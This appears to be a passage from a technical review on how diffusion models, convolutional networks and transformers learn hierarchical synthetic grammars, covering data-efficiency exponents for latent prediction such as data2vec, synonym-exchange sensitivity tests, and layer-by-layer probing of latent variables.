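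Correlations in the data aren't enough to produce such a peak. As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues used a random field with no hierarchy, in which correlations decay as a power of distance. The distance over which changes were correlated in this field kept increasing until the noise was complete. This result doesn't show that text comes from a tree, since other kinds of hidden structure could also make tokens change together.

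Favero and colleagues looked instead at the order in which diffusion models learn natural data. They trained a 12-layer transformer to denoise masked text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and generated about a million tokens at each of several stages. Up to about 70 million training tokens, the generated text had no detectable correlations between tokens. After a billion, words fitted their neighbours but sentences made little sense, and by ten billion the text was coherent over longer stretches. They also used Llama 2, a separate language model, to predict the next token in the generated text. As the diffusion model's training progressed, context from further back in the text helped improve these predictions.

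An image model trained on ImageNet showed a similar order. Favero and colleagues compared its images with real ones using the layers of an existing classifier. The statistics of the early layers, which respond to local details, became realistic first, followed by those of successively deeper layers.

These results support the prediction that coherence spreads from short to long range, but they don't test the exponent. The text model saw its data only once, so more data also meant more training steps. A learner that only memorised longer and longer strings would also improve in the same order.

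### Clustering one level at a time

Korchinski and colleagues cite estimates that large language models train on at least 100,000 times as many words as a child hears before becoming competent in a language. They suggest that predicting raw tokens may be part of the reason. Several existing methods instead train a network to predict its own activations, including data2vec, a 2022 method for speech, images and text, and the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) proposed by Yann LeCun.

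They first studied the idea without a neural network, in an algorithm called iterative latent clustering. An earlier section described its first round, which groups token tuples by the symbols that occur near them. The full algorithm repeats that round at every level:

1. For each tuple, count how often each symbol appears at a fixed place in a cousin tuple, meaning one with the same grandparent but a different parent. Dividing by the total gives a list of $v$ probabilities, the tuple's context vector.
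2. Sort the $mv$ context vectors into $v$ clusters. Synonyms have the same true context vector, so each cluster should correspond to one parent.
3. Replace every tuple with the label of its cluster. The new sequence is $s$ times shorter.
4. Treat the labels as tokens and start again, until the level just below the root.

Each round is as easy as the first because the level-1 symbols of a random hierarchy model form another random hierarchy model with the same $v$, $m$ and $s$ but one fewer level. The algorithm can also use the same training sequences in every round.

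In the running example, the differences between parents' context vectors begin to exceed the sampling noise at about 21,845 sequences, the same threshold as for the second step of last-token prediction. Reliable clustering requires more sequences by a constant factor.

Korchinski and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers every level below the root, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

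$$P \ge C\left[vm + \frac{vm^3}{1-f}\right]\log\frac{Lvm}{\delta},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The first term ensures that every tuple appears often enough, and the second makes the context vectors precise enough. Depth enters only through the logarithm, because the estimates have to be good at all levels at once. With $\delta = 0.01$, going from depth 5 to depth 10 in the running example raises the bound by only about 6%.

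The theorem makes three assumptions besides $f < 1$. The grammar must be balanced, meaning that every permitted tuple has probability of order $1/(mv)$, and separated, meaning that the context vectors of any two parents differ by at least a constant times $\sqrt{1-f}/m$. The clustering method must return the right groups whenever the errors are at most an eighth of the separation. Errors can't build up under these conditions, because each round either recovers the groups exactly or fails.

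Separation is the least secure assumption. The known correlation formulas give the typical length of a context vector after subtracting the average, but not the distance between every pair. Korchinski and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that random rules should make these vectors point in unrelated directions, which would keep them apart.

The algorithm stops below the root because the sequences contain no information about the root labels. The root symbols are equally likely, as are the rules for each one, so all $mv$ top-level tuples are equally common, and they have no surrounding context that could distinguish them. In the hand-worked grammar, a learner can discover that PQ, RR, QP, PR, QQ and RP are the permitted top pairs. But there are 15 ways to divide six pairs into three groups of two, and all 15 produce the same sequences. The learner needs labels to find the right division,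 though only on the order of $mv$ of them.

In tests with $L = 5$, $s = 3$ and $v = 8$, the number of sequences needed for 50% accuracy grew as $m^{3.1 \pm 0.3}$. Learning from tokens would require a number that grows as $m^6$ at this depth.

### A network that learns the same way

Korchinski and colleagues then built a neural version with $L-1$ stacked modules. Each module has a predictor, which learns to predict cousin symbols from a tuple, and a clusterer, which learns to give tuples with similar predictions the same label. These labels are the input to the next module. The network is given $s$ but not the number of symbols at each level.

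All modules were trained together by gradient descent. At $L = 4$, $s = 3$ and $v = 10$, the measured exponent was about 2.9, with an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 5 for learning from tokens. The fit excludes the smallest value, $m = 7$; including it lowers the exponent to about 2.7. In a direct test of depth, networks trained on grammars with 3 to 7 levels needed about the same number of sequences at each depth.

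The $m^3$ scaling doesn't require the modules to share error signals. It remained when Korchinski and colleagues blocked gradients between the modules, so that each learned only from its own two tasks.

### Why data2vec climbs the tree without a stack

Data2vec uses two copies of one network, called the student and the teacher, instead of the stacked network's separate modules for the levels of the tree. The student receives a sequence with some tokens masked, and the teacher receives the complete sequence. At each masked position, the student is trained to predict the average activation of the teacher's last few layers. The teacher isn't trained directly. Instead, its weights slowly follow the student's.

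Korchinski and colleagues explain how this can recover the tree. An untrained teacher's activations at a position mostly reflect the token there, so the student begins with ordinary masked-token prediction. From about $v m^3$ sequences, it learns to identify level-1 symbols. As the teacher's weights catch up with the student's, its activations at a masked position also come to contain the parent of the hidden token. The student must now predict that parent, and the nearest tuple of level-1 symbols is again only three rules away. In doing so, the student learns to identify level-2 symbols, which then appear in the teacher's activations too, and the process continues up the tree.

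The argument treats the gradual process as separate phases and rests on two assumptions. The first is that the teacher's activations linearly encode every latent variable learned so far. Korchinski and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which could read each level from the teacher's output at training sizes that scaled as $v m^3$. The second, also used for last-token prediction, is that gradient descent picks up any correlation once it exceeds the sampling noise. Earlier experiments and one-step gradient calculations support this, but Korchinski and colleagues don't prove it for data2vec.

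On the same grammars as in the previous section's masked-token experiment, the amount of data that data2vec needed to recover the root grew as $m^{2.8}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 in the exponent. Over the range tested, an exponent of 3 means a 13-fold increase, compared with 69-fold for masked tokens. The scaling also held when data2vec was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences, so it doesn't only reflect the number of training steps.

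These experiments confirm the exponents but not the 512-fold saving calculated for the running example. With fresh data at every step, the constant factors also depend on how quickly each method optimises, and Korchinski and colleagues warn against comparing these factors across objectives.

The analysis bears on H-JEPA, a proposal to stack several JEPAs into a hierarchy. An explicit stack adds little if data2vec already discovers one level after another, and Korchinski and colleagues call it largely redundant. This could explain why such stacks have so far brought only moderate improvements. Their own stacked network and data2vec have the same exponent, but one could still need several times less data than the other. Some recent image and video methods also predict several layers of a teacher at once, with excellent reported results. Korchinski and colleagues consider these closer to data2vec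 than to a stack of JEPAs, but haven't analysed them.

### Latent prediction on real data

All of these experiments on latent prediction used synthetic grammars. Korchinski and colleagues propose testing this on real data by training data2vec and a next-token predictor with the same architecture on increasing amounts of data. Their theory predicts a large gap between the two models when data are scarce and similar representations when data are abundant.

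Existing work on natural data mostly doesn't measure how the training target changes the amount of data required. *Efficient Self-supervised Learning with Contextualized Target Representations for Vision, Speech and Language* (2023) introduced a faster version of data2vec to reduce the compute needed for training, not the number of examples. For language models, researchers have so far tried latent prediction alongside next-token prediction. *ER-JEPA* (2026) extends one such method, LLM-JEPA, by replaying past training examples.

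*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by treating next-token prediction as a JEPA that pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. It argues that pairs with less content in common need more data, which resembles the path-length rule that more distant targets give a weaker training signal. But its theorem covers a different kind of JEPA, and the extension to language models is heuristic.

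Text may also be a harder case for latent prediction than images. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of the possible targets. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) points out that this works only if the average represents the alternatives well. When several very different words could fill a gap in a sentence, the average of their activations may not correspond to any of them. The network can make prediction easier by giving the alternatives similar activations, but this discards the distinctions between them and can end with the network giving every input the same activations.

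The theory of data2vec avoids this problem by assuming that different probability distributions over a hidden symbol always lead to clearly different average activations, so averaging loses nothing the learner needs. Experiments on a random hierarchy model with 16 symbols per level are consistent with this assumption. It is unknown whether the assumption holds for a language model, whose vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

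## Testing layers by exchanging synonyms

According to the theory, a network's layers should replace each tuple with a representation of its parent, then do the same one level up. Test error and loss don't show whether this happens, because they measure only how well the network predicts. Checking it requires a definition of "represents". One option is to say that a layer represents a latent variable if changing the variable in the data changes the layer's activations, but changing only the variable's expansion does not.

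A random hierarchy model suits this test well because the generating program can change the choice made at any node of the tree and generate new tokens below it.

### Synonym sensitivity

Cagnetta and colleagues used this idea to examine the networks that they had trained to name the root. Take a sequence $x$, and replace the expansion of every level-$l$ symbol with a randomly chosen synonym. Call the result $T_l x$. The sensitivity of layer $k$ to this exchange is

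$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(T_l x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y)\rVert^2\rangle},$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $k$, $y$ is an unrelated sequence from the same grammar, and the angle brackets denote averages. A value near 1 means that exchanging synonyms moves the activations about as far as switching to an unrelated sequence. A value of 0 means that the layer is invariant, so its activations don't change at all.

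In the hand-worked grammar, the sequence ccca comes from the level-1 symbols PR. Each pair has only one synonym, so $T_1$ turns ccca into abbb. The two sequences differ at every position but have the same parents, so the exchange would greatly change the output of a layer that copied the tokens but would not change the output of one that encoded only the parents. The level-2 exchange replaces PR with QP, the other expansion of Y, and might produce baab. Under this exchange, the output would stay the same only if the layer encoded nothing but the root.

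Earlier studies of trained networks used other measures, such as the mutual information between a layer and its input. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that this quantity is ill-defined when the activations are a deterministic function of the input, as they are in an ordinary network. Synonym sensitivity avoids the problem because it uses only distances between activations.

### Replacing a symbol or only its expansion

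Low sensitivity has two possible explanations. The layer may have grouped the synonyms, or it may ignore that part of the sequence altogether. The second possibility matters in last-token prediction, where a network with little data uses only the nearest tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart therefore compared two interventions on the same node:

- **Symbol replacement** puts a different, randomly chosen symbol at the node and generates new tokens below it.
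- **Rule resampling** keeps the symbol but draws its production rule again, which also leads to new tokens below it.

Both interventions affect the same span. A layer that encodes the span's symbol should respond when the symbol is changed but not when the span is replaced with a synonym. A layer that ignores the span should respond to neither intervention.

The hand-worked grammar gives an example. Suppose that the network sees ccc and has to predict the last token, which is a. The two interventions act on the left-hand symbol, P:

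| Intervention | Left-hand symbol | Visible tokens | Best prediction for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | P | ccc | a |
| rule resampling | P | abc | a |
| symbol replacement | Q | bac | c |
| symbol replacement | R | bbc | a or c, equally likely |

Resampling the rule changes two of the three visible tokens but not the best prediction, while replacing the symbol does change the prediction. A layer that encodes the left-hand symbol should have the same activations in the first two rows and different ones in the last two.

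In the experiments, Cagnetta and Wyart always changed the second-to-last symbol of a level so that the target stayed the same. With 16 tokens, this symbol spans tokens 13 and 14 at level 1, tokens 9 to 12 at level 2, and tokens 1 to 8 at level 3. An ideal predictor of token 16 needs exactly these three latent variables and token 15.

Their paper is inconsistent about how it scores the responses. The correct definition of the underlying quantity appears in the later work on scaling laws by Cagnetta and colleagues. They first standardise each unit's activation so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. They then compute the cosine similarity between the activations before and after an intervention $T$,

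$$q_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Tx)\big],$$

where $\hat h$ denotes the standardised activations, scaled so that identical activations give $q_T = 1$.

The formula in the 2024 paper defines two such similarities, $r$ for rule resampling and $s$ for symbol replacement (this $s$ is not the branching factor). Its figure then plots $r/s$, labelled as a relative sensitivity, which falls from about 1 to about 0 as the network learns. A ratio of similarities would do the opposite. If a layer has learned the symbol, $r$ might be 0.98 and $s$ might be 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.6. The plotted curves instead fit

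$$\frac{1-r}{1-s},$$

which is 0.05 for the same numbers. This reading is an inference from how the curves behave, but it also makes the two papers' measures agree. For standardised activations, the average squared distance between the original and the altered version is proportional to one minus their similarity. The ratio therefore compares squared distances, as $S_{k,l}$ does, with symbol replacement taking the place of an unrelated sequence.

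### Why invariance should start one layer up

A single linear map generally can't give all synonyms the same value, as an earlier section showed for one grammar by counting conditions. A first-layer unit of the tree-shaped convolutional network has $vs$ weights, one for each symbol in each position of a tuple. For its weighted sum to be the same for all synonyms of a parent, these weights must satisfy $m-1$ equations per parent, or $v(m-1)$ in total. Unless $m \le s+1$, the only solutions are generally weights that give every tuple the same value. The running example has 224 equations for 64 weights.

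The hand-worked grammar is within this limit, since $m = 2$ and $s = 2$, but a linear unit still can't do the whole job. Write $w_1$ for the weights on the first token of a pair and $w_2$ for those on the second. Invariance requires

$$\begin{aligned}
w_1(a)+w_2(b) &= w_1(c)+w_2(c),\\
w_1(b)+w_2(a) &= w_1(a)+w_2(c),\\
w_1(b)+w_2(b) &= w_1(c)+w_2(a).
\end{aligned}$$

In one solution, $w_1(a) = w_1(b) = 1$, $w_2(b) = -1$ and the other weights are zero. The unit then outputs 1 for both expansions of Q and 0 for all four expansions of P and R. Every other solution gives the same values up to rescaling and an added constant. An invariant linear unit can therefore separate Q from the other two symbols, but it can't tell P from R.

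The nonlinear function at the end of the first layer removes this limit. The second layer forms weighted sums of nonlinear features of each pair, and with enough features it can assign the same value to all of a parent's expansions and different values to different parents. But it only adds up the contributions of neighbouring level-1 symbols, so the same limit applies one level higher, and invariance to the expansions of level-2 symbols cannot appear before the third layer. In general, invariance at level $l$ should begin in layer $l+1$.

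### Classifiers learn all levels together

For classification, Cagnetta and colleagues first measured $S_{2,1}$, the second layer's sensitivity to exchanges of token tuples. They trained convolutional networks on grammars of different depths and vocabulary sizes, with $n_c = m = v$. For every grammar, the sensitivity fell steeply once the training set was large enough. When they divided the training-set sizes by $n_c m^L$, the curves for different grammars overlapped. The second layer therefore becomes invariant to these exchanges at the same training-set size where the network learns to classify.

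They then measured invariance for every layer and level with $L = 3$, $s = 2$ and $n_c = m = v = 8$. Invariance at level $l$ began in layer $l+1$, as expected from the counting argument. It appeared at the same training-set size for all levels, and the test error also fell at that size.

The simultaneous change follows from the order of the thresholds. In classification, the bottom level of rules needs the most labelled examples, about 4,096 in this grammar. A network trained on 2,000 sequences has more than enough data for the upper rules, but it can't use those rules without the symbols they apply to. Once the training set is large enough for the bottom level, the network can learn the other levels too.

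"Simultaneous" here means at the same training set size. Cagnetta and colleagues compared networks that had finished training on sets of different sizes, so the lower layers could still become invariant before the upper ones within a single training run.

In the small network from the one-step gradient calculation, grouping synonyms also lowers the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in it. Synonyms end up with the same response, so the rank approaches $v$. Cagnetta and colleagues note that deep networks trained to classify images also typically have low-rank weights, but this similarity alone doesn't show that those networks group synonyms.

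### Predictors learn the levels in order

In last-token prediction, the order of the thresholds is reversed: the level-1 symbol nearest the target takes the least data, and the higher-level symbols, which span more distant tokens, take more. The theory therefore predicts that the levels should appear one after another. The table gives the thresholds for two settings that researchers tested, both with $L = 4$ and $s = 2$:

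| Latent variable | Span | Slower law, $v=16$, $m=4$ | Faster law, $v=16$, $m=4$ | Slower law, $v=24$, $m=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| level 1 | tokens 13–14 | 1,365 | 1,365 | 6,912 |
| level 2 | tokens 9–12 | 21,845 | 5,461 | 249,000 |
| level 3 | tokens 1–8 | 350,000 | 21,845 | 9.0 million |

The slower law describes a learner that groups synonyms separately in each part of the sequence, while the faster law describes one that reuses the same groupings across parts.

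Cagnetta and Wyart trained convolutional networks in the first setting, with $v = 16$ and $m = 4$. With small training sets, the relative sensitivity was close to 1, meaning that the layers responded about equally to both interventions. As the training set grew, the relative sensitivity fell to nearly 0, first for level 1, then for level 2 and then for level 3. The drops came at about the same training-set sizes as the steps in the test loss. Only layers above layer $l$ became invariant at level $l$.

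These networks have the same type of architecture as the classifiers, with layers matched to the tree. The change from simultaneous to sequential learning is therefore good evidence that the training target sets the order. Both the slower law and the faster one predict this order, so the order alone doesn't distinguish them.

For transformers, Cagnetta and colleagues followed the last layer during training in the second setting, with $v = 24$ and $m = 6$. They plotted the similarities for the two interventions separately, which reveals an intermediate stage that a single ratio would hide:

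1. Before training, the similarities differed from one intervention to another, because interventions higher in the tree alter more of the input.
2. At the first drop in the loss, nearly all the similarities rose to 1. The exception was the similarity after replacing token 15, the target's neighbour. At this stage the model relied almost entirely on that token, so it was invariant to changes elsewhere because it ignored them.
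3. As training continued, the similarities after symbol replacement dropped one level at a time, starting with level 1, and stayed low. The model had begun to use more distant parts of the sequence.
4. The similarities after rule resampling also dipped at these transitions, but then recovered to nearly 1.

The test needs both interventions because, in the second stage, rule resampling alone would have suggested that the model already encoded every latent variable, when it had learned none of them. The dip and recovery in the fourth stage suggest that the model first responds to the tokens in a new span before it has fully grouped their synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network at depth 4, with the running example's $v = 32$ and $m = 8$.

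These results show an order in training time, which agrees with the order in training-set size that Cagnetta and Wyart found. They agree because online training uses more examples as it takes more steps.

### What invariance leaves open

A layer can pass the test without identifying the symbol. The linear unit described above outputs 1 for Q and 0 for P and R. Resampling the rule never changes its output, and replacing the symbol often does, so its relative sensitivity is 0. But the unit doesn't distinguish P from R. The score can miss this kind of merging because it averages over all replacements.

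Invariance shows what information a layer has discarded, but not where in the activations the remaining information is or what form it takes. One layer might use a separate direction in its activations for each possible value of a symbol. Another might mix the symbol with its neighbours, so that a later layer could recover it only through a nonlinear calculation. Both could be perfectly invariant to rule resampling and respond equally strongly to symbol replacement.

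A layer with low sensitivity to synonym exchange may still retain some information about which synonyms were present. The measures use squared distances, so a sensitivity of 0.01 means that exchanging synonyms typically moves the activations a tenth as far as switching to an unrelated sequence does. A later layer could amplify this small difference.

With symbol replacement, the new symbol may also not fit the rest of the tree. In the hand-worked example, the original right-hand symbol was R, and no symbol expands into QR. The visible tokens bac are still the start of a grammatical sequence only because the last token is hidden. In the larger grammars, $f$ is 0.25, so about three quarters of random replacements don't fit the original neighbouring symbol. When the visible tokens largely determine that neighbour, the network may be responding partly to ungrammatical input. Rule resampling doesn't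 have this problem because it always produces a grammatical sequence.

The evidence about which layer encodes which level comes from convolutional networks, whose connections already impose part of the order. A unit in layer $k$ receives input from only $s^k$ tokens, so no unit below layer $l$ can cover the whole span of a level-$l$ symbol. The counting argument explains only the one additional layer.

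A transformer has no such restriction, because attention can combine information from distant tokens in any layer. The published similarities are only for its last layer, which directly produces the prediction. They show that the trained model uses the latent variables, but not which layer each one first appears in. Finding that out requires measurements throughout the network, for example with linear probes.

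## Probing transformers trained on synthetic grammars

Researchers have trained transformers on synthetic grammars and examined every layer, during and after training, to find where the models represent latent variables.

This work claims that the networks' predictions match those of exact inference, that the latent variables can be read from the activations, and that the networks run the exact inference algorithm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network could match those predictions with a different algorithm, and a variable could be readable without affecting the network's predictions.

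### A grammar with adjustable correlations

Garnier-Brun and colleagues examined all three claims on the close relative of the random hierarchy model mentioned in the first section. Their sequences have 16 tokens and come from a binary tree of depth 4. The grammar has four symbols and uses the same rule table at every level. Each symbol has four rules, so the table uses all 16 possible pairs and every string of 16 tokens is grammatical.

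In a random hierarchy model this would be the case $f = 1$, in which the tokens are uncorrelated. Here the correlations come from unequal rule probabilities. Each rule has a log-normal weight $e^{\xi}$, with $\xi$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its probability is this weight divided by the total weight of the parent's four rules. Some expansions are therefore several times as common as others. The resulting correlations don't fall with distance in visible steps, and the threshold formulas of the earlier sections don't apply to them.

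Garnier-Brun and colleagues could also remove correlations above a chosen level, a method they call hierarchical filtering. The generating program draws each symbol at that level independently, given only the root, with the same probability it would have in the full grammar. Below that level, the ordinary rules apply.

In the hand-worked grammar, for example, the root symbol Y expands into QP or PR. With a cut at level 1, the left symbol (Q or P) and the right symbol (P or R) are chosen independently, each with equal probability, so Y can also produce QR and PP, which the grammar forbids. Each position has the same statistics as before, but the two positions now depend on each other only through the root.

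With 16 tokens, a cut at level 3 leaves two blocks of eight tokens linked only through the root. A cut at level 2 leaves four blocks of four, a cut at level 1 leaves eight pairs, and a cut at level 0 leaves 16 separate tokens. Each filtered grammar has its own version of belief propagation, so together with the uncut grammar there are five exact predictors to compare with a trained network.

### Predictions that match, mistakes included

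The networks were encoders, which are transformers where every position can attend to every other. They had four layers with one attention head each. Some learned to predict the root, and others to predict a single masked token at a random position.

With enough labelled data from the full grammar, the classifiers predicted the root perfectly. This is weak evidence of exact inference, because the tokens determine the root and a network can pick the right symbol with only rough probabilities. The classifiers needed more examples to match belief propagation on partly filtered data, where the tokens leave the root uncertain.

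In a more telling test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues took classifiers trained on filtered sequences and tested them on unfiltered ones, where belief propagation with the cut is no longer the best method. The classifiers' accuracy still matched that of belief propagation with the cut. A classifier trained on the full grammar and tested on filtered sequences also matched the accuracy of the exact algorithm for its training grammar.

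The networks were trained only on the correct symbol, never on probabilities, which makes the close match in probabilities mentioned in the first section more notable. In the masked-token task, the match held, with more scatter, even for strings of 16 tokens drawn completely at random. These strings are very unlike the training data, so a table of memorised cases would probably have failed on them.

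Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already found a close match on a much larger scale. Their grammars have six layers of rules, and each rule produces two or three children, so sentences can be up to 729 tokens long and the shape of the tree varies between sentences. The harder grammars have only three symbols per level, which makes many stretches of text look like valid groups by coincidence.

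The models were the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and were trained to predict every next token. On the hardest grammar, the standard model's predictions diverged from the true next-token probabilities by an average of 0.0046 per token. A variant in which attention depends on the relative distance between tokens reduced this to 0.0004. The models' completions were also too varied to be explained by memorisation of a small set of sentences.

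Garnier-Brun and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, in which transformers had to predict the most probable tree of a sentence and could fall short of the optimal algorithm when the grammar was highly ambiguous. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' results don't address that difficulty, because in their data the tree's shape is fixed and no pair has two possible parents.

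### The order in which levels are learned

The five versions of belief propagation can also show how much of the hierarchy a network uses partway through training. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained networks on the full grammar and repeatedly compared the networks' predictions with those of each version. Early in training, the predictions were closest to those of the version cut at level 0, which ignores all structure between the root and the tokens. They then moved closer to those of versions with higher and higher cuts, and ended closest to those of the uncut version.

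During masked-token training, accuracy on the filtered test sets changed in clear steps. When the network learned a new level, it began to rely on correlations that the more heavily filtered sequences lack, and its accuracy on those sequences fell to that of the mismatched belief propagation. This training took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about ten for root classification.

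Both tasks showed a bottom-up order within a single training run, which the synonym exchanges on fully trained classifiers couldn't reveal.

In the filtering experiments, the stages are inferred from predictions alone. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, also checked which latent variables were readable at each stage. The data came from a random hierarchy model in which every symbol can have two or three children, with $v = 8$ and $L = 3$. The transformers were built like GPT-2, had 6 or 12 layers, and learned to predict the last token.

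Parley tested them on 27-token sentences, in which every symbol has three children. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 has this shape. The loss fell in stages, and at one checkpoint per stage Parley fitted linear probes to the activations:

| Training steps | Newly readable latent variable | What the loss reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | none | last two tokens, pairs and triples confused |
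| 16,384 | parent of tokens 22–24 | last two tokens, read as part of a triple |
| 262,144 | parent of tokens 19–21 | last eight tokens |
| 2,097,152 | level-2 symbol above tokens 1–9 | all 26 visible tokens |

In the first stage, the network can't distinguish a sentence that ends in a triple from one that ends in a pair preceded by another token. By Parley's approximation for large grammars, this ambiguity adds $(1-f)\ln 2$ to the loss, or 0.52 nats at $f = 1/4$. If the network recognises tokens 22 to 24 as a triple, the last three tokens are very probably a triple too, and the extra loss disappears. The latent variable is useful here because it reveals the shape of the tree.

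Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, seem to contradict this picture of learning in stages. They trained small transformers on hand-designed grammars and divided the loss among subgrammars, the parts of a grammar that can be generated from one symbol. They proved that the excess loss on the whole language is a sum of contributions from its top-level subgrammars, each averaged over the contexts in which the subgrammar occurs. In their experiments, the loss on all the subgrammars fell in parallel instead of one after another.

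The sum rule allows parallel learning but doesn't require it. Schulz and colleagues proved that parallel learning follows if a training step that improves one subgrammar never harms another, and they suspect that their small grammars meet this condition. Cagnetta and Wyart's models learned in stages instead. Schulz and colleagues attribute the difference to their own grammars, which allow unlimited recursion, and to their models, which predict every token instead of only the last.

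Garnier-Brun and colleagues masked random positions and still saw the stages, so always predicting the last token can't be the whole reason for them. The two results may also be compatible. Schulz and colleagues sort the loss by the part of the grammar that produced each token, while the stages concern how much context the network uses. A network could improve on every subgrammar at once and still learn to use nearby context before distant context in each. Nobody has yet tested this on a single set of grammars.

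### Reading latent variables layer by layer

To find where the network encodes the latent variables, Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze an encoder trained to predict masked tokens. They then trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and ancestor level. Each probe predicted a token's ancestor at that level from the layer's activations at the token's position.

Probes on layer n were accurate for a token's ancestors up to level n, and worse for higher ones. For example, layer 1 was enough to find a token's parent, and layer 2 to find its grandparent. When the training data had a cut, the probes could recover ancestors only up to the cut, even from the last layer.

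These probes were small nonlinear networks with 64 hidden units, trained on 16,384 labelled sequences. Probes this flexible might compute the ancestors themselves, but they all had the same design and training data, so their flexibility can't explain why they did better on later layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16. Accuracy fell somewhat, but the progression through the layers remained. The next section explains other ways a good probe score can mislead.

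They also kept the encoder frozen and trained only the final readout on labels to classify the root. Reaching the best accuracy took substantially fewer labels than training from scratch, and this was also true when the encoder was fine-tuned. The encoder had therefore already learned much of what it needed to find the root during masked-token training.

This result may not fully carry over to a random hierarchy model, where unlabelled sequences contain no information about which top-level tuples share a root. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' grammar uses the same rules at the top as at lower levels, so whatever a network learns about grouping pairs lower down could also apply at the top.

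Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes on their much longer sentences. Each probe combined the last layer's activations at all positions, with weights that depended only on position, and named a token's ancestor. The accuracies on their hardest grammar, in percent, were:

| Ancestor level | GPT-2, standard positions | GPT-2, relative positions | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
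| 2 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The untrained network serves as a control. Its activations are random functions of the tokens, yet probes still predict the level-5 ancestor correctly in more than two thirds of cases. The evidence that training builds the latent variables is therefore how much higher the trained models score than this control.

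A model that reads from left to right first has access to a whole span at the span's last token, so that is the natural place to store the span's latent variable. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the activations at this token or its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the latent variable, and that this information built up gradually across layers and over training.

DeBERTa, an encoder trained on masked tokens, did well on the lower levels but worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that restoring a masked token requires only about 20 of its neighbours, so a model can do this without learning the upper levels. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' encoders learned every level from masked tokens, which suggests that masking isn't an obstacle in itself. But each full sequence was only 16 tokens long, and training took about 1,000 passes over the data.

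### Where attention goes

Attention weights show which positions each layer combines. Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged them over 10,000 sequences for each masked-token network. With the cut at level 0, attention was nearly uniform, as expected when the tokens' only structure is their link to the root. With higher cuts, the weights formed blocks that grew to about the size of the groups the filter left intact.

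In networks trained on the full grammar, early layers combined nearby tokens and later layers combined larger groups, as a computation that moves up the tree would. The classifiers' maps also contained blocks, but showed no clear division of work between layers. Their readout received all 16 positions, so no single position had to collect the information.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's models, attention depended mainly on the distance between tokens. After subtracting the average attention at each distance, they found a second pattern in which the last token of one span attended strongly to the last token of the adjacent span. They connect this to dynamic programming, the standard method for parsing when the tree's shape is unknown. If two adjacent spans form a larger one and the model stores each span's symbol at its last token, the last token of the second span has to read from the last token of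 the first.

One of their comparisons weakens the argument. They trained a version of GPT-2 with fixed attention, in which each head averages the preceding tokens over a window of set length. This model can't direct attention to span boundaries, yet probes found the ancestors in it about as accurately as in the relative-position model, with 93.5% accuracy at level 5. On the hardest grammar, its predictions were also closer to the true distribution than those of the standard GPT-2. Ordinary models may use boundary attention to find the latent variables, but probes can also read those variables from a transformer without it.

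### Exact inference in a few layers

A trained transformer can run an inference algorithm only if it has enough layers. With one layer per step, the upward and downward sweeps of belief propagation would take eight layers on a tree of depth 4. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used networks with four layers and showed that four are enough in principle, because the network can avoid the downward sweep by storing more at each position.

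In this construction, each position stores the usual upward list, which gives the probabilities of its current ancestor's values. It also stores a table of the probabilities of the token's values given each possible value of that ancestor. In every layer, attention fetches the upward list from the neighbouring branch. The feed-forward layer then combines the fetched list with the rules to move the position's list and table up one level.

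The hand-worked grammar needs only two such layers. Take the sequence ccca with its last token hidden, and follow the table at that position:

1. The neighbouring token is c. If the parent is P, the hidden token must be c, because P expands into cc. If the parent is R, it must be a, because R expands into ca. The parent can't be Q, which has no expansion that starts with c.
2. The neighbouring pair is cc, which comes from P. Only two top-level rules start with P, and they give PQ and PR. Step 1 ruled out Q, so the right-hand parent is R and the hidden token is a.

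The answer is the same as with two sweeps, but this method needs more memory because the table has an entry for every combination of ancestor value and token value. With $q$ symbols and depth $L$, each position needs $q(q+2) + L$ numbers. For $q = 4$ and $L = 4$ this is 28, well within the 128 that the networks had. For $q = 32$ and $L = 5$ it would be 1,093.

If the tree's shape is unknown, a more general method called the inside-outside algorithm has to replace belief propagation. For every stretch of text and every symbol, its inside pass calculates the probability that the symbol would produce that stretch. Its outside pass then calculates how well each possibility fits the rest of the sentence. A 25-word sentence has 325 such stretches, whereas a binary tree over 16 tokens has only 31 nodes.

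In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a transformer would have to be to run this algorithm. Their construction processes one span length per layer, from short to long and then back. A sentence of $n$ words takes $2n-1$ layers, each with one attention head for every latent symbol in the grammar. An English grammar with 1,600 such symbols and 25-word sentences would need about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, and 80,000 numbers per position. BERT, the masked-token model they had in mind, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 768 numbers per position.

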